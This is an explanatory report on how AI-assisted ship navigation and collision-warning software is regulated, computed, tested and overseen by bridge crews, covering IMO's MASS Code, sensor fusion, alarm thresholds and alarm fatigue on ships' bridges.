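# Human oversight and audit records for AI-assisted navigation, collision warning and port dispatch

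## Who runs a ship, and where software now advises or acts

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person supervise, question and overrule software that helps navigate a ship or organise port traffic. An audit record is stored data that someone else can later use to work out what the software recommended, what the person did, and when. Ships now carry software that detects other vessels, warns of collisions and proposes course changes, and on a few ships the software also makes those changes. Ports use related software to schedule pilots, tugs and berths.

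Early discussion of autonomous ships focused on vessels with nobody on board. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, reports that the focus has since shifted to supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations, all of which still rely on people aboard or ashore. Kei is a vice president of ABS, an American body that sets technical standards for ships. The autonomous ships that entered service in Japan in 2025 and 2026, for example, sail with a crew.

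### The people on board and ashore

A merchant ship under way always has a navigational watch, a small team on the bridge, where the crew steers the ship. The officer of the watch leads the team, usually for four hours, and decides course and speed from minute to minute within the master's orders. The master, or captain, commands the ship and has the final say on its safety, even against the owner's wishes. Because masters cannot always be on the bridge, they leave standing orders on when the officer must call them, such as in fog or when another ship will pass closer than a stated distance. A collision warning at night therefore reaches the officer of the watch first, and the officer must judge whether to wake the master.

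In harbours and narrow channels, a pilot comes aboard, a local expert who knows the tides, shoals and tugs. The pilot advises on course, speed and tug orders, and usually gives the helm orders directly, but the master keeps command and can overrule the pilot.

Ashore, the shipping company sets the crew's procedures and decides what equipment to buy beyond the legal minimum. Most AI navigation products are optional purchases of this kind. The flag State is the country where the ship is registered. Its maritime authority, which international texts call the Administration, decides whether the ship may sail and sets the minimum number of crew. Flag States leave much of the inspection work to classification societies, private bodies such as ABS, Norway's DNV and Japan's ClassNK, which publish technical rules and decide whether a ship's structure, machinery and systems meet them. The port authority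 decides which ships may enter, when, and which berth they use. Many ports also have a vessel traffic service, a shore centre whose staff follow ships by radar and radio and decide what information, warnings or instructions to send them.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sits above all of these. It is the United Nations agency in which governments agree on the world's shipping rules. It has no inspectors of its own in ports, and flag States apply its rules to their ships.

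### What the watch works with

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance of an object, and the direction of the aerial gives its bearing. Radar works without the other ship's cooperation, so it is the main aid at night and in fog. However, rain and waves clutter the picture, and a small wooden or plastic boat may return hardly any echo.

The automatic identification system (AIS) depends on ships' cooperation. Each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by VHF radio, and every ship and shore station in range can plot it. The main treaty on ship safety, the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume,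 not its weight.) The amendments annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) leave those thresholds unchanged. Many fishing boats and yachts fall below them and never appear on the AIS display. A wrongly set or falsified unit shows a ship in the wrong position. The same amendments let ships carry a successor, the VHF data exchange system, in place of AIS from 1 January 2028. The new system can check a digital signature on a message, which makes it harder to fake a position, but ships do not have to carry it.

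The electronic chart shows the ship's satellite position on a digital map of depths, buoys and traffic lanes, and sounds an alarm if the ship is heading for shallow water. Officers often overlay radar and AIS targets on the chart so they can work from one display.

COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, sets out how ships must avoid each other. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way, and the other holds its course and speed unless the first fails to act. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship ahead. COLREG also requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing, a safe speed, and avoiding action that is early and large enough for the other ship to notice. But it doesn't define in miles how close is too close, and it relies on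 the ordinary practice of seamen, so two competent officers can differ about when to turn. Developers of collision-warning software therefore have to choose a numerical threshold for a decision that the regulations leave to judgement.

### Advice, remote operation and software that acts

With an advisory system, the software warns or recommends, and a person on the bridge decides and acts. This is the most common arrangement. Radars on large merchant ships have worked this way for decades, tracking other vessels automatically and sounding an alarm when one is going to pass too close. Newer products add cameras and image recognition. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, from June 2026, describes most of the recent AI navigation ventures as aids to the bridge team.

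A product's name does not reliably show whether the software advises or acts. MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026) reports that ClassNK joined a project in August 2026 that will use "Samsung Autonomous Ship", a navigation system from the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries, on a commercial vessel of the Evergreen line. The project will measure how much the system reduces fuel use and greenhouse gas emissions. Despite its name, such a system is advisory if an officer approves each change of route and speed, but not if it steers within limits by itself.

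Remote operation means that somebody outside the ship operates one or more of its functions, usually from a remote operations centre ashore. This is still rare for whole ships. IMO (2026) described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships in May 2026 as limited, with a growing number in trials. Japan's MEGURI2040 programme uses shore support in commercial service. The Nippon Foundation (2026), the charity that finances the programme, reported in March that it had built shore centres that can support several vessels at once. This is more limited than operating a ship from ashore, because a crew supported by a centre remains in control.

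International law also restricts moving the watch ashore. The 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, STCW, requires the officer of the watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it, such as the chartroom. IMO's new code for autonomous ships lets a flag State designate a remote operations centre as such a place. One delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience with these centres to decide the point, according to the main IMO report on the committee session that adopted the code. The committee's working group kept the provision.

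The Japanese container ship Genbu is the clearest commercial example of a ship whose software selects and carries out manoeuvres by itself. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives its size as 5,689 gross tons and 134.9 metres, and dates its first regular service to 30 January 2026, on a route linking Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo. ClassNK had certified it four days earlier. The foundation describes the ship's autonomy as equivalent to "Level 4", meaning that it can navigate without human help within defined boundaries, such as a specific route or a mapped stretch of coast (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). A Level 5 ship could do the same anywhere and in all conditions. Genbu involves a shipyard (Kyokuyo), a manager (Ikous) and an operator (Suzuyo Marine), all named in MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation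 to Domestic Container Ship* (2026), as well as the classification society and the ministry that approved it.

Genbu is one of four ships in the second stage of MEGURI2040, along with a passenger ferry, a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship and a second container ship. The programme began in February 2020 to relieve crew shortages as Japan's population falls and to reduce accidents caused by human error, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). All four ships had passed the transport ministry's inspection by 25 March 2026.

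NYK (2026), the Japanese shipping group, describes the inspection as having two steps. Inspectors first examine the design before the equipment is installed. A ship that passes becomes an "initial-stage autonomous ship", on which people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After a second inspection, the ship may run autonomously with its ordinary crew and without the developers aboard. The ferry, Olympia Dream Seto, passed the two steps in July and December 2025. It can carry 500 passengers, and The Nippon Foundation presents it as the first ferry of its kind to sail a scheduled route without human intervention in designated waters. Its operator, Kokusai Ryobi Ferry, was more cautious in a December 2025 news item from JST, Japan's science and technology agency, aiming to make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better. Since a certificate fixes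 only how much the software may do, a record of each crossing is needed to establish how much the crew let it do.

Leaving the bridge empty goes a step further and was still being studied in mid-2026. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the software company Avikus agreed to work out how a very large ore carrier could sail with nobody on the bridge. The concept covers only low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage.

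One ship can use all three arrangements in a single day. An officer may steer out of harbour with a warning system running, hand the coastal leg to the software, and have an engineer ashore operate a pump. Asking who controls a given function is therefore more precise than asking whether a ship is autonomous.

### The MASS Code

IMO's International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) takes the same function-by-function approach. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code defines a MASS as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Its definitions distinguish functions that run autonomously from functions that somebody operates remotely, with or without people on board, but contain no scale of levels like the Japanese one.

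The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. It says that every MASS "should" have a valid safety certificate, whereas SOLAS amendments from the same session set out what ships "shall" carry. The Code binds a ship only as far as its flag State chooses to apply it, and it supplements the mandatory treaties, which still apply in full. It also preserves the chain of command, and IMO stresses that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board.

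The IMO's Code for autonomous ships covers only cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, and the resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes cargo high-speed craft, warships, government ships on non-commercial service, and passenger ferries such as Olympia Dream Seto. It also excludes Genbu, which trades between Japanese ports, because chapter I generally covers only international voyages. Japan approved both ships under national safety standards from 2024, so experience with these two, the best-known autonomous ships in commercial service, does not show how well the Code works.

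Much of the MASS Code sets goals and leaves the means open. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the autonomous-ship group at IMarEST, a professional institute of marine engineers, calls this sensible for a fast-moving technology in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026. But Talbot worries about the gap between a requirement and an engineer's proof that a particular system meets it. For example, the Code expects a ship to respond safely when conditions exceed what its systems can handle, but somebody still has to decide which wind, sea or visibility conditions mark that limit and what evidence would show that the response is safe. Talbot warns that the sector will fragment if every supplier, classification society and regulator answers these questions separately.

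IMO plans to gather such evidence in an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry apply the voluntary Code and report what happens. The committee agreed in May 2026 to hold one, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how it should run, so the committee passed the task to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, sets that session for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, the committee has therefore not settled the framework for the phase, including the reporting template, its data fields and the repository for the reports. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the session to finish the framework. These choices will determine what regulators learn about how people and software share the work on real voyages.

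Work on a mandatory version is due to start in 2028. The committee aims to adopt it by 1 July 2030, along with a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, noting that it may have to revisit the date. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO need not complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the mandatory code. Governments could therefore adopt binding rules before all the evidence is in. Some delegations argued in May that the quality of the rules should come before meeting the 2030 date.

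### Where the Code stops

A ship is a MASS if it uses autonomous or remotely operated technology to augment or replace functions the crew would otherwise perform. The preamble to the Code expressly says that a great deal of automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. Chapter 2 adds the condition that the Code applies when the flag State's Administration considers compliance with the other instruments impracticable or insufficient.

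On a cargo ship with a full bridge team, a program may warn of collisions and suggest a turn, but the officer still keeps the lookout, applies COLREG and gives the helm order. The program does not make it impracticable to comply with SOLAS or STCW, so the Administration has little reason to apply the Code. Much of the collision-warning software now at sea probably falls outside the Code for this reason.

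The wording is ambiguous. "Augmenting" could describe any good warning system, and the Code's definition of a control action includes collecting and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. On a literal reading, software that analyses radar tracks unaided is already autonomous. The condition in chapter 2 prevents that reading from covering every radar set by letting the flag State decide, but two flag States may then decide differently about the same product.

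The Code can also apply to a ship with a full crew, because its provisions cover individual autonomous or remote functions even when people on board handle everything else. DNV lists this among the Code's most important features. If a company connects its advisory software to the autopilot, so that the software makes the turn while the officer watches, the collision-avoidance function may come under the Code.

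The Code's provisions on human oversight and data logging do not apply to a system that only advises. Such a system falls under the ordinary instruments, which, according to the Code's preamble, were written on the assumption that a minimum crew would be on board to do the work. COLREG requires that crew to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and a warning program is one of those means.

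## How a collision warning and a recommended manoeuvre are computed

A collision-warning program detects objects around the ship, merges the detections into one track per vessel, predicts where each vessel will go, and calculates how close it will come. A program that also recommends a manoeuvre then works out which COLREG rule applies and searches for a course or speed that keeps the ship clear of other vessels. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so a boat that every sensor misses cannot trigger a warning.

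### Detecting other vessels

Radar gives a distance and bearing for each echo, AIS gives the data that each ship broadcasts, and a camera gives a box around part of an image. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares how finely each sensor measures. X-band radar, which has the shorter wavelength of the two common marine types, can separate objects 1 to 15 metres apart in distance and 0.5 to 1 degree apart in bearing. At a range of five nautical miles, one degree spans about 160 metres, so two fishing boats side by side can produce a single echo. S-band radar works better in bad weather because of its longer wavelength, but it picks out small targets less well.

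A camera can reveal a wooden boat that returns hardly any radar echo, but haze, rain and darkness degrade the image. Thermal cameras work at night, though heavy rain weakens their signal too. Both kinds show distant boats in little detail. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a camera, radar and AIS and was tested on a voyage near Zhoushan in China. The camera has 1,920 pixels across a view of about 63 degrees, so a 10-metre boat three nautical miles away is only about three pixels wide.

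AIS has different weaknesses. Its positions come from each ship's satellite receiver and are normally accurate to about 10 metres, but a crew can switch off its AIS unit. Jamming can block the satellite signal, and spoofing, the broadcast of counterfeit signals, can make a receiver calculate a false position. Colin Gillespie, head of loss prevention at the ship insurer NorthStandard, warns in Shipping Australia's *A.I. deployment cuts high-severity close ship encounters by 52%* (2026) that recent conflicts have exposed such interference on a large scale.

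Radar still measures distance and bearing correctly during an attack of this kind, because it does not need satellites. If spoofing affects only the ship carrying the system, all the AIS symbols on its display shift away from their radar echoes. An officer can notice the problem by comparing the two, but a program that relies on AIS alone cannot make that comparison.

### Merging detections into tracks

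The program next has to work out which AIS report, radar echo and camera box belong to the same vessel. The result is a track: one position, course and speed per vessel, updated over time. NavEYE measures how badly an AIS report and a radar echo disagree with this formula:

D = √[(Δlat/σlat)² + (Δlon/σlon)² + (Δspeed/σspeed)² + (Δcourse/σcourse)²]

Each Δ is the difference between the two sensors' values for a quantity, and each σ is the error the developers expect in that quantity. The program discards any pair with D above 3. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one-to-one combination with the smallest total disagreement.

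The value of σ affects how well the system can detect a false position. NavEYE sets σ to 0.005 degrees for latitude, so a false AIS position can lie up to 0.015 degrees (0.9 nautical miles) north of the radar echo and still match it if everything else agrees.

Once it has a match, the program averages the two positions and gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller expected error:

AIS weight = σ²radar / (σ²radar + σ²AIS)

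Radar error grows with distance, so the merged position of a distant ship relies mostly on AIS. This is reasonable when the AIS position is correct, but a false one does the most harm at long range, where early warnings are generated.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on 135 minutes of recordings from open water, narrow channels and ports. About 83% of the AIS-radar matches were correct, and the program found about 80% of the true pairs. Matches between camera images and the merged tracks were 97% correct in open water, 75% in narrow channels and 80% in ports. The researchers chose the camera-matching settings separately for each type of water, so a ship entering port would have to change settings to get these results. A wrong match can attach one ship's name and speed to another ship's echo, and an officer who then calls that name on the radio reaches the wrong ship.

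To measure accuracy, the team put a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry. The merged track had a typical position error of about 70 metres, compared with 87 for AIS alone and 215 for radar alone. On average, its speed was off by 0.64 knots and its course by 9.9 degrees.

Tracks can also jump when a sensor drops out. In a simulated loss of AIS, switching straight to radar moved the plotted position by 210 metres. Blending the new measurements with a projection of the old track cut the jump to 23 metres. The display is steadier, but for a few seconds it shows a position that is partly predicted.

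### Predicting the closest approach

Most warning systems assume that both ships will hold their course and speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship, the ship carrying the system, and let v be the other ship's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then:

TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

The term r·v is the product of the eastward components plus the product of the northward components. It is negative when the ships are getting closer.

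Suppose own ship heads north at 15 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west at 10 knots. With the eastward component first, the calculation is:

r = (3, 4) nautical miles

v = (−10, 0) − (0, 15) = (−10, −15) knots

r·v = 3 × (−10) + 4 × (−15) = −90

|v|² = 10² + 15² = 325

TCPA = 90/325 = 0.277 hours = 16.6 minutes

CPA = |(3 − 2.77, 4 − 4.15)| = |(0.23, −0.15)| = 0.28 nautical miles

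The ships start 5 miles apart and will pass about 510 metres apart if nobody acts. That figure is the distance between reference points on the ships, such as their antennas, so the gap between the hulls of two large ships would be smaller.

The calculated CPA is very sensitive to the other ship's course. If the track is wrong by 10 degrees, roughly NavEYE's average error, the CPA could come out anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56 miles. At 0.02 miles the ships would collide, while many officers would accept 0.56 miles in busy water. The uncertainty shrinks as the ships approach, because a course error has less time to throw off the predicted position.

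Assuming that a ship will hold a steady course causes errors even with perfect sensors. A ship about to turn at a buoy may look dangerous until it turns, and a ship on a safe course may turn towards danger.

### Setting the alarm limits

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test for a threat, in which the ships must be closing and both the CPA and the TCPA must be below set limits. With limits of 0.5 miles and 12 minutes, the CPA in the encounter above is below its limit from the start. The alarm sounds 4.6 minutes later, when the TCPA has fallen to 12 minutes and the ships are about 3.6 miles apart.

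The table shows the effect of other limits in the same encounter. The fourth column gives the new CPA if own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard as soon as the alarm sounds, ignoring the time the turn takes. The last column measures nuisance as the area of sea around own ship in which any vessel with the other ship's course and speed would set off the alarm. This area is twice as wide as the CPA limit, and its length is the distance the ships close within the TCPA limit.

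| Limits (CPA, TCPA) | Alarm sounds | Range at alarm (miles) | CPA after the turn (miles) | Alarm area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles, 20 minutes | At once | 5.0 | 1.42 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 miles, 12 minutes | After 4.6 minutes | 3.6 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 miles, 6 minutes | After 10.6 minutes | 1.8 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1 mile, 12 minutes | After 4.6 minutes | 3.6 | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 miles, 12 minutes | Never | – | – | 1.8 |

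Cutting the time limit from 12 minutes to 6 halves the alarm area, but the same turn then leaves only 0.35 miles between the ships. The officer would have to turn about 60 degrees to get back to 0.9 miles. Raising the distance limit to 1 mile doubles the alarm area but does not make this warning come any earlier. If the limit is lowered to 0.25 miles, the alarm never sounds, although the ships still pass 0.28 miles apart.

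No single alarm setting suits a whole voyage, because passing another ship at half a mile is routine in a harbour approach but worrying in mid-ocean. Officers who hear too many needless alarms start to ignore them.

### Deciding which rule applies

To recommend a manoeuvre, the program must also determine which ship has to keep clear. In the example, the other ship is 37 degrees to the right of own ship's bow and the two paths cross, so own ship must give way. COLREG also requires the give-way ship to avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. On its present course, own ship would cross a third of a mile ahead of the other ship's bow.

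Many encounters are harder to classify. Under COLREG, a ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, the line straight out from the other ship's side. But COLREG gives no angle for a head-on meeting, so each developer has to choose one. Suppose one program counts a ship as head-on within 5 degrees either side of dead ahead, and another within 15. If a ship is 10 degrees off the bow and approaching on a nearly opposite course, the first program would classify the encounter as crossing and the second as head-on. The first would plan for one ship to hold its course, and the second for both to turn to starboard, so two ships with different settings could wrongly predict each other's manoeuvres.

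Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov point out that the drafters left the rules vague so that human intuition and common sense would guide the final decision. A program replaces that judgement with fixed numbers that it applies in every encounter.

Some of the facts that determine which rule applies are also hard to detect. The crossing rule applies only when the ships can see each other. In fog, neither ship is entitled to hold its course and expect the other to keep clear, so the program needs data on visibility as well as the ships' positions. A trawling vessel has priority over an ordinary cargo ship, but its AIS message shows that it is trawling only if the crew has entered that status.

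Most of these rules deal with two ships at a time, which creates a further problem when several ships meet. Own ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. COLREG leaves such conflicts to good seamanship, which is difficult to turn into code.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

The size of a turn matters as well as its direction. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at the 12-minute alarm, it passes 0.96 miles away, behind the other ship. If it turns only 10 degrees, the CPA falls to 0.15 miles, which is worse than doing nothing. The smaller turn removes the lead own ship had in crossing ahead but is not enough to take it safely behind. A program therefore has to calculate the result of each manoeuvre before recommending it. Methods for doing this differ in how much an investigator can reconstruct afterwards.

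A rule-based method follows fixed instructions. The system that Sitorus and colleagues built halves the engine power and turns to starboard by a fixed angle whenever it finds a threat. If there are several threats, it ranks them by this score, where a, b and c are weights that the developer chooses:

Risk = a/TCPA + b/CPA + c × closing speed

Anyone with the logged positions, speeds, limits and weights can repeat the calculation and see why the system chose the turn. The system responds only to the ship with the highest score, so a turn away from that ship may lead towards another.

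The researchers built in this weakness to test a method for finding failures. They trained a second program to steer two other ships in simulation so as to cause a collision. It succeeded in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, and programs trained with two other methods succeeded in 58 and 54. These results show that a fully readable method can still be unsafe, but they don't measure how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic, because the other ships were steered to hit it.

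An optimising method compares many possible manoeuvres and picks the best by a stated measure. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, use a planner that tries different changes of course and speed and adds up seven costs for each. The costs cover:

- collision risk
- COLREG compliance and changes in how the ship is handling the encounter (two costs)
- departure from the planned speed and course (two costs)
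- change from the previous speed and course (two costs)

The planner selects the option with the lowest total cost and repeats this every five seconds. If the log keeps the costs of the rejected options, an investigator can see, for instance, that a turn to port was rejected because of its COLREG cost. Jose and colleagues use the same comparison to generate explanations for navigators. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether the developer weighted each cost correctly.

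*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses a ship's velocity, meaning its course and speed, by optimisation within hard limits. For each nearby ship that meets the CPA and TCPA thresholds, the program rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision if that ship kept its own course and speed. It also rules out velocities that would pass on the wrong side under COLREG or run the ship into shallow water. From what is left, it picks the velocity closest to the planned one. To allow for sensor errors, the program enlarges the forbidden zone around each ship, which makes a collision less likely but forces more detours. An investigator can check afterwards which limits ruled out the original course.

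If no velocity satisfies every limit, the program sets the target speed to zero. But a large ship may need miles to stop, and other ships can still run into it. So far, Patil and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation.

A learned method gets its behaviour from examples. *Learning human collision avoidance behavior for autonomous ships* describes a system trained on the decisions of navigators in a bridge simulator. It uses fuzzy inference, a set of if-then rules that can apply partly, as when a ship is "fairly close". An investigator can inspect these rules, although the numbers in them come from the training data. Neural networks are harder to interpret. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how their many connected parameters make decisions opaque to operators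 ashore and to seafarers nearby. Rerunning the same version of a network on the same inputs may reproduce its recommendation but does not explain it.

For all these methods, a log entry for the example encounter would need the tracks, the settings and the software version as well as the time of the alarm.

### Performance at sea and in tests

The most detailed recent detection figures come from a manufacturer, Orca AI. *Lloyd's Register assesses AI navigation technology in live vessel trial* (2026) describes a five-day Mediterranean voyage in which the company's cameras watched for other vessels from the top of a container ship's bridge. An assessor from Lloyd's Register, the British classification society, was on board. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles, and the team made 98 observations, 63% of them in congested conditions, covering 739 relevant targets.

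Orca AI reports a precision of 94% (the share of the system's detections that were real objects) and a recall of 98.6% (the share of real objects that the system detected). It also says the system correctly detected 635 of the 739 targets, which is 86%. With 635 correct detections, a recall of 98.6% would imply only about 644 real objects. The published account does not explain the difference.

The trial also used Orca AI's own screen and recordings, along with radar, AIS and visual observation, to establish which objects were there. An object that all of these missed would not count as an error. The company says the cameras picked up small and unlit boats that radar failed to identify, which is the main reason to install them. It does not say how many such boats there were, or how many vessels the officers would have found without the system.

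A larger study by Orca AI and NorthStandard, covering 139 container ships and 10.8 million nautical miles, measured close encounters instead of detections. According to Shipping Australia, serious close encounters fell by 52% between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12. The reduction was smaller in some busy waters, at 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the China Sea and the Sea of Japan.

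Both periods came after installation, so the study does not compare ships with and without the system. The fall could be due to crews learning to use the system, but it could also be due to a change of season, route or company procedure, since the published account mentions no group of similar ships without the system. The 52% fall is therefore weak evidence of what an owner would gain by installing it.

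Published tests of collision avoidance include even fewer numbers. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, used its simulator to test the navigation software VOYAGER AI on 55 standard traffic scenarios from DNV. MARIN scored how safe, predictable and COLREG-compliant the software's decisions were, but the report doesn't include the scores.

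Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, reports the equipment maker Anschütz's claim that its system performed "excellently" in more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, but gives no count of failures. Robosys compared its VOYAGER AI software with human navigators in bridge simulators at the Australian Maritime College, and says the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range. Laursen does not give the number of participants. The result suggests that other officers could predict the software's behaviour, but average human behaviour may not be safe enough.

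Independent researchers have published clearer results on a small scale. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, with no collisions or rule violations. Both vessels ran the same planner, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a human who behaves differently. Twenty encounters are also too few to establish safety, because a system that failed in 14% of encounters would still have about a 5% chance of completing all twenty without a failure.

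Comparing systems is also difficult. Tengesdal and Johansen found that in most of the studies they reviewed, researchers used their own simulators, chose their own situations and judged the results by eye or on non-standard measures. Common scenarios such as DNV's would solve part of this problem if testers published the scores.

Any claim that software improves safety also needs a figure for how ordinary crews perform without it. *AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025), from the German maritime research centre Fraunhofer CML, analysed a year of AIS data from the container ship Maersk Brownsville and found 305 encounters in 2023 to which COLREG applied. Ships broke the rules in eight of these encounters, and the Maersk ship was at fault in five of the eight. There were two near misses. One ship cannot represent the world fleet, and AIS data leave out the small craft that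 cameras are supposed to find. If crews are at fault in 5 of every 305 encounters, a trial would need roughly 2,800 encounters with a system and as many without it to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the system halves that rate.

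## Why alarms are missed, ignored or switched off

A collision warning helps only if somebody on the bridge notices it, understands it and still has time to act. It competes with alerts from the electronic chart, the radios, the engines and the fire detectors, and on some ships these sound so often that the crew mute them without reading them. The watch alarm is a separate safeguard for an officer who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but crews sometimes leave it off.

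### How an alert reaches the officer

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) sets out a common system for alerts on the bridge. IMO recommends that governments apply it to equipment installed from 1 July 2014. "Alert" is the general term, and "alarm" is one of four alert priorities.

| Priority | Meaning | Signal | If nobody acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|
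| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, the ship or its machinery; somebody must act at once | A separate IMO code covers this | A separate IMO code covers this |
| Alarm | The bridge team must pay attention and act at once to avoid a hazard | Flashing message and a lasting sound | The crew can silence it, but the sound returns after 30 seconds |
| Warning | No immediate hazard, but one may develop | Flashing message and a brief sound | It repeats or becomes an alarm within 5 minutes |
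| Caution | Something needs more than ordinary attention | Steady message | No acknowledgement needed |

When an officer acknowledges an alarm, the sound and the flashing stop, and a steady indication stays on until the condition ends. Officers have to acknowledge alarms one at a time, but they can temporarily silence all of them with a single action at the central alert panel. A collision or grounding alert sounds only at the equipment responsible for it, such as the radar, because the officer needs the traffic picture to judge the danger.

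In the earlier crossing example, the 12-minute alarm starts again 30 seconds after the officer silences it, unless the officer acknowledges it. Once acknowledged, it stays quiet even if the officer forgets about the other ship, so an acknowledgement shows only that somebody pressed a button.

Makers of optional products, such as AI lookout systems, use the same definitions to set the priority of their own alerts. Classing every close pass as an alarm makes each pass harder to miss but adds to the noise on the bridge.

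Chapter 13 of the MASS Code builds on this system. IMO kept the 2010 principle that one situation should, where practicable, produce no more than one alert. The Code adds that the design should allow the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones, to be kept low. Because one person ashore may supervise several ships, the workstation should group alerts by ship and let the operator transfer one ship's alerts to another workstation. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to silence or acknowledge its alerts, though other stations may display them. The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times.

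The Code also calls for alerts that a conventional ship does not need. One sounds when the ship enters a fallback state, the predefined condition it adopts when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, and another sounds if it cannot enter that state. But the chapter sets no maximum number of alerts per hour, so a designer can follow its principles and still give the operator more alerts than one person can handle.

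### How often alarms sound

*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports alarm counts from the bridges of two passenger ships of the same design. Both ships were less than three years old and complied with the 2010 standard. No single log covered all the bridge equipment, so observers from Lloyd's Register recorded every alarm by hand. Their counts include alerts that IMO classes as warnings.

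| Voyage | Duration | Alarms | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| Strait of Gibraltar, at night | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |

The sea was calm and visibility good on all three voyages. Alarms came most often near ports and traffic lanes, where officers most need to concentrate. At Gibraltar the rate peaked at 74 an hour, almost all from the electronic charts and radars. The two officers on watch guessed afterwards that they had heard 50 to 70 alarms in total, less than half the real number. They navigated mainly by looking out of the windows while a quartermaster muted the alarms. That was a sensible way to keep a lookout, but anyone muting alarms that quickly could easily mute a genuine collision warning.

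The two longer voyages averaged 9.5 alarms an hour in open sea, 18.3 near the coast and 27.9 in confined waters. A 2004 study of three passenger ships found rates of 3.2, 10.8 and 26.2 respectively. Five ships are too few to establish a trend, but alarms were still frequent on these two bridges despite the newer rules and equipment.

One person ashore supervising three ships that each produced 9.5 alarms an hour would face about 28 an hour. Grouping the alarms by ship would show where each came from but would not reduce the total. Under the industrial standard IEC 62682, 12 an hour is probably the most that one operator can handle.

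Engine rooms can have even more alarms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships. Fewer than half of the ships kept below 30 alarms an hour, a looser benchmark, according to the trade publication Riviera. Lloyd's Register reports elsewhere that one cruise ship's engine room averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22. Crews evidently stop noticing many of the alarms they hear, so a survey relying on their estimates would understate the problem.

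*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports the views of 65 officers on 15 ships, 31 of whom worked on the bridge. The bridge officers said that, of the ten alarms they met most often, about a quarter required them to act and about a third were "read and quickly forgotten". During a major fault or a demanding operation, 71% at least sometimes had to accept alarms without time to read them. One said that "you have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe".

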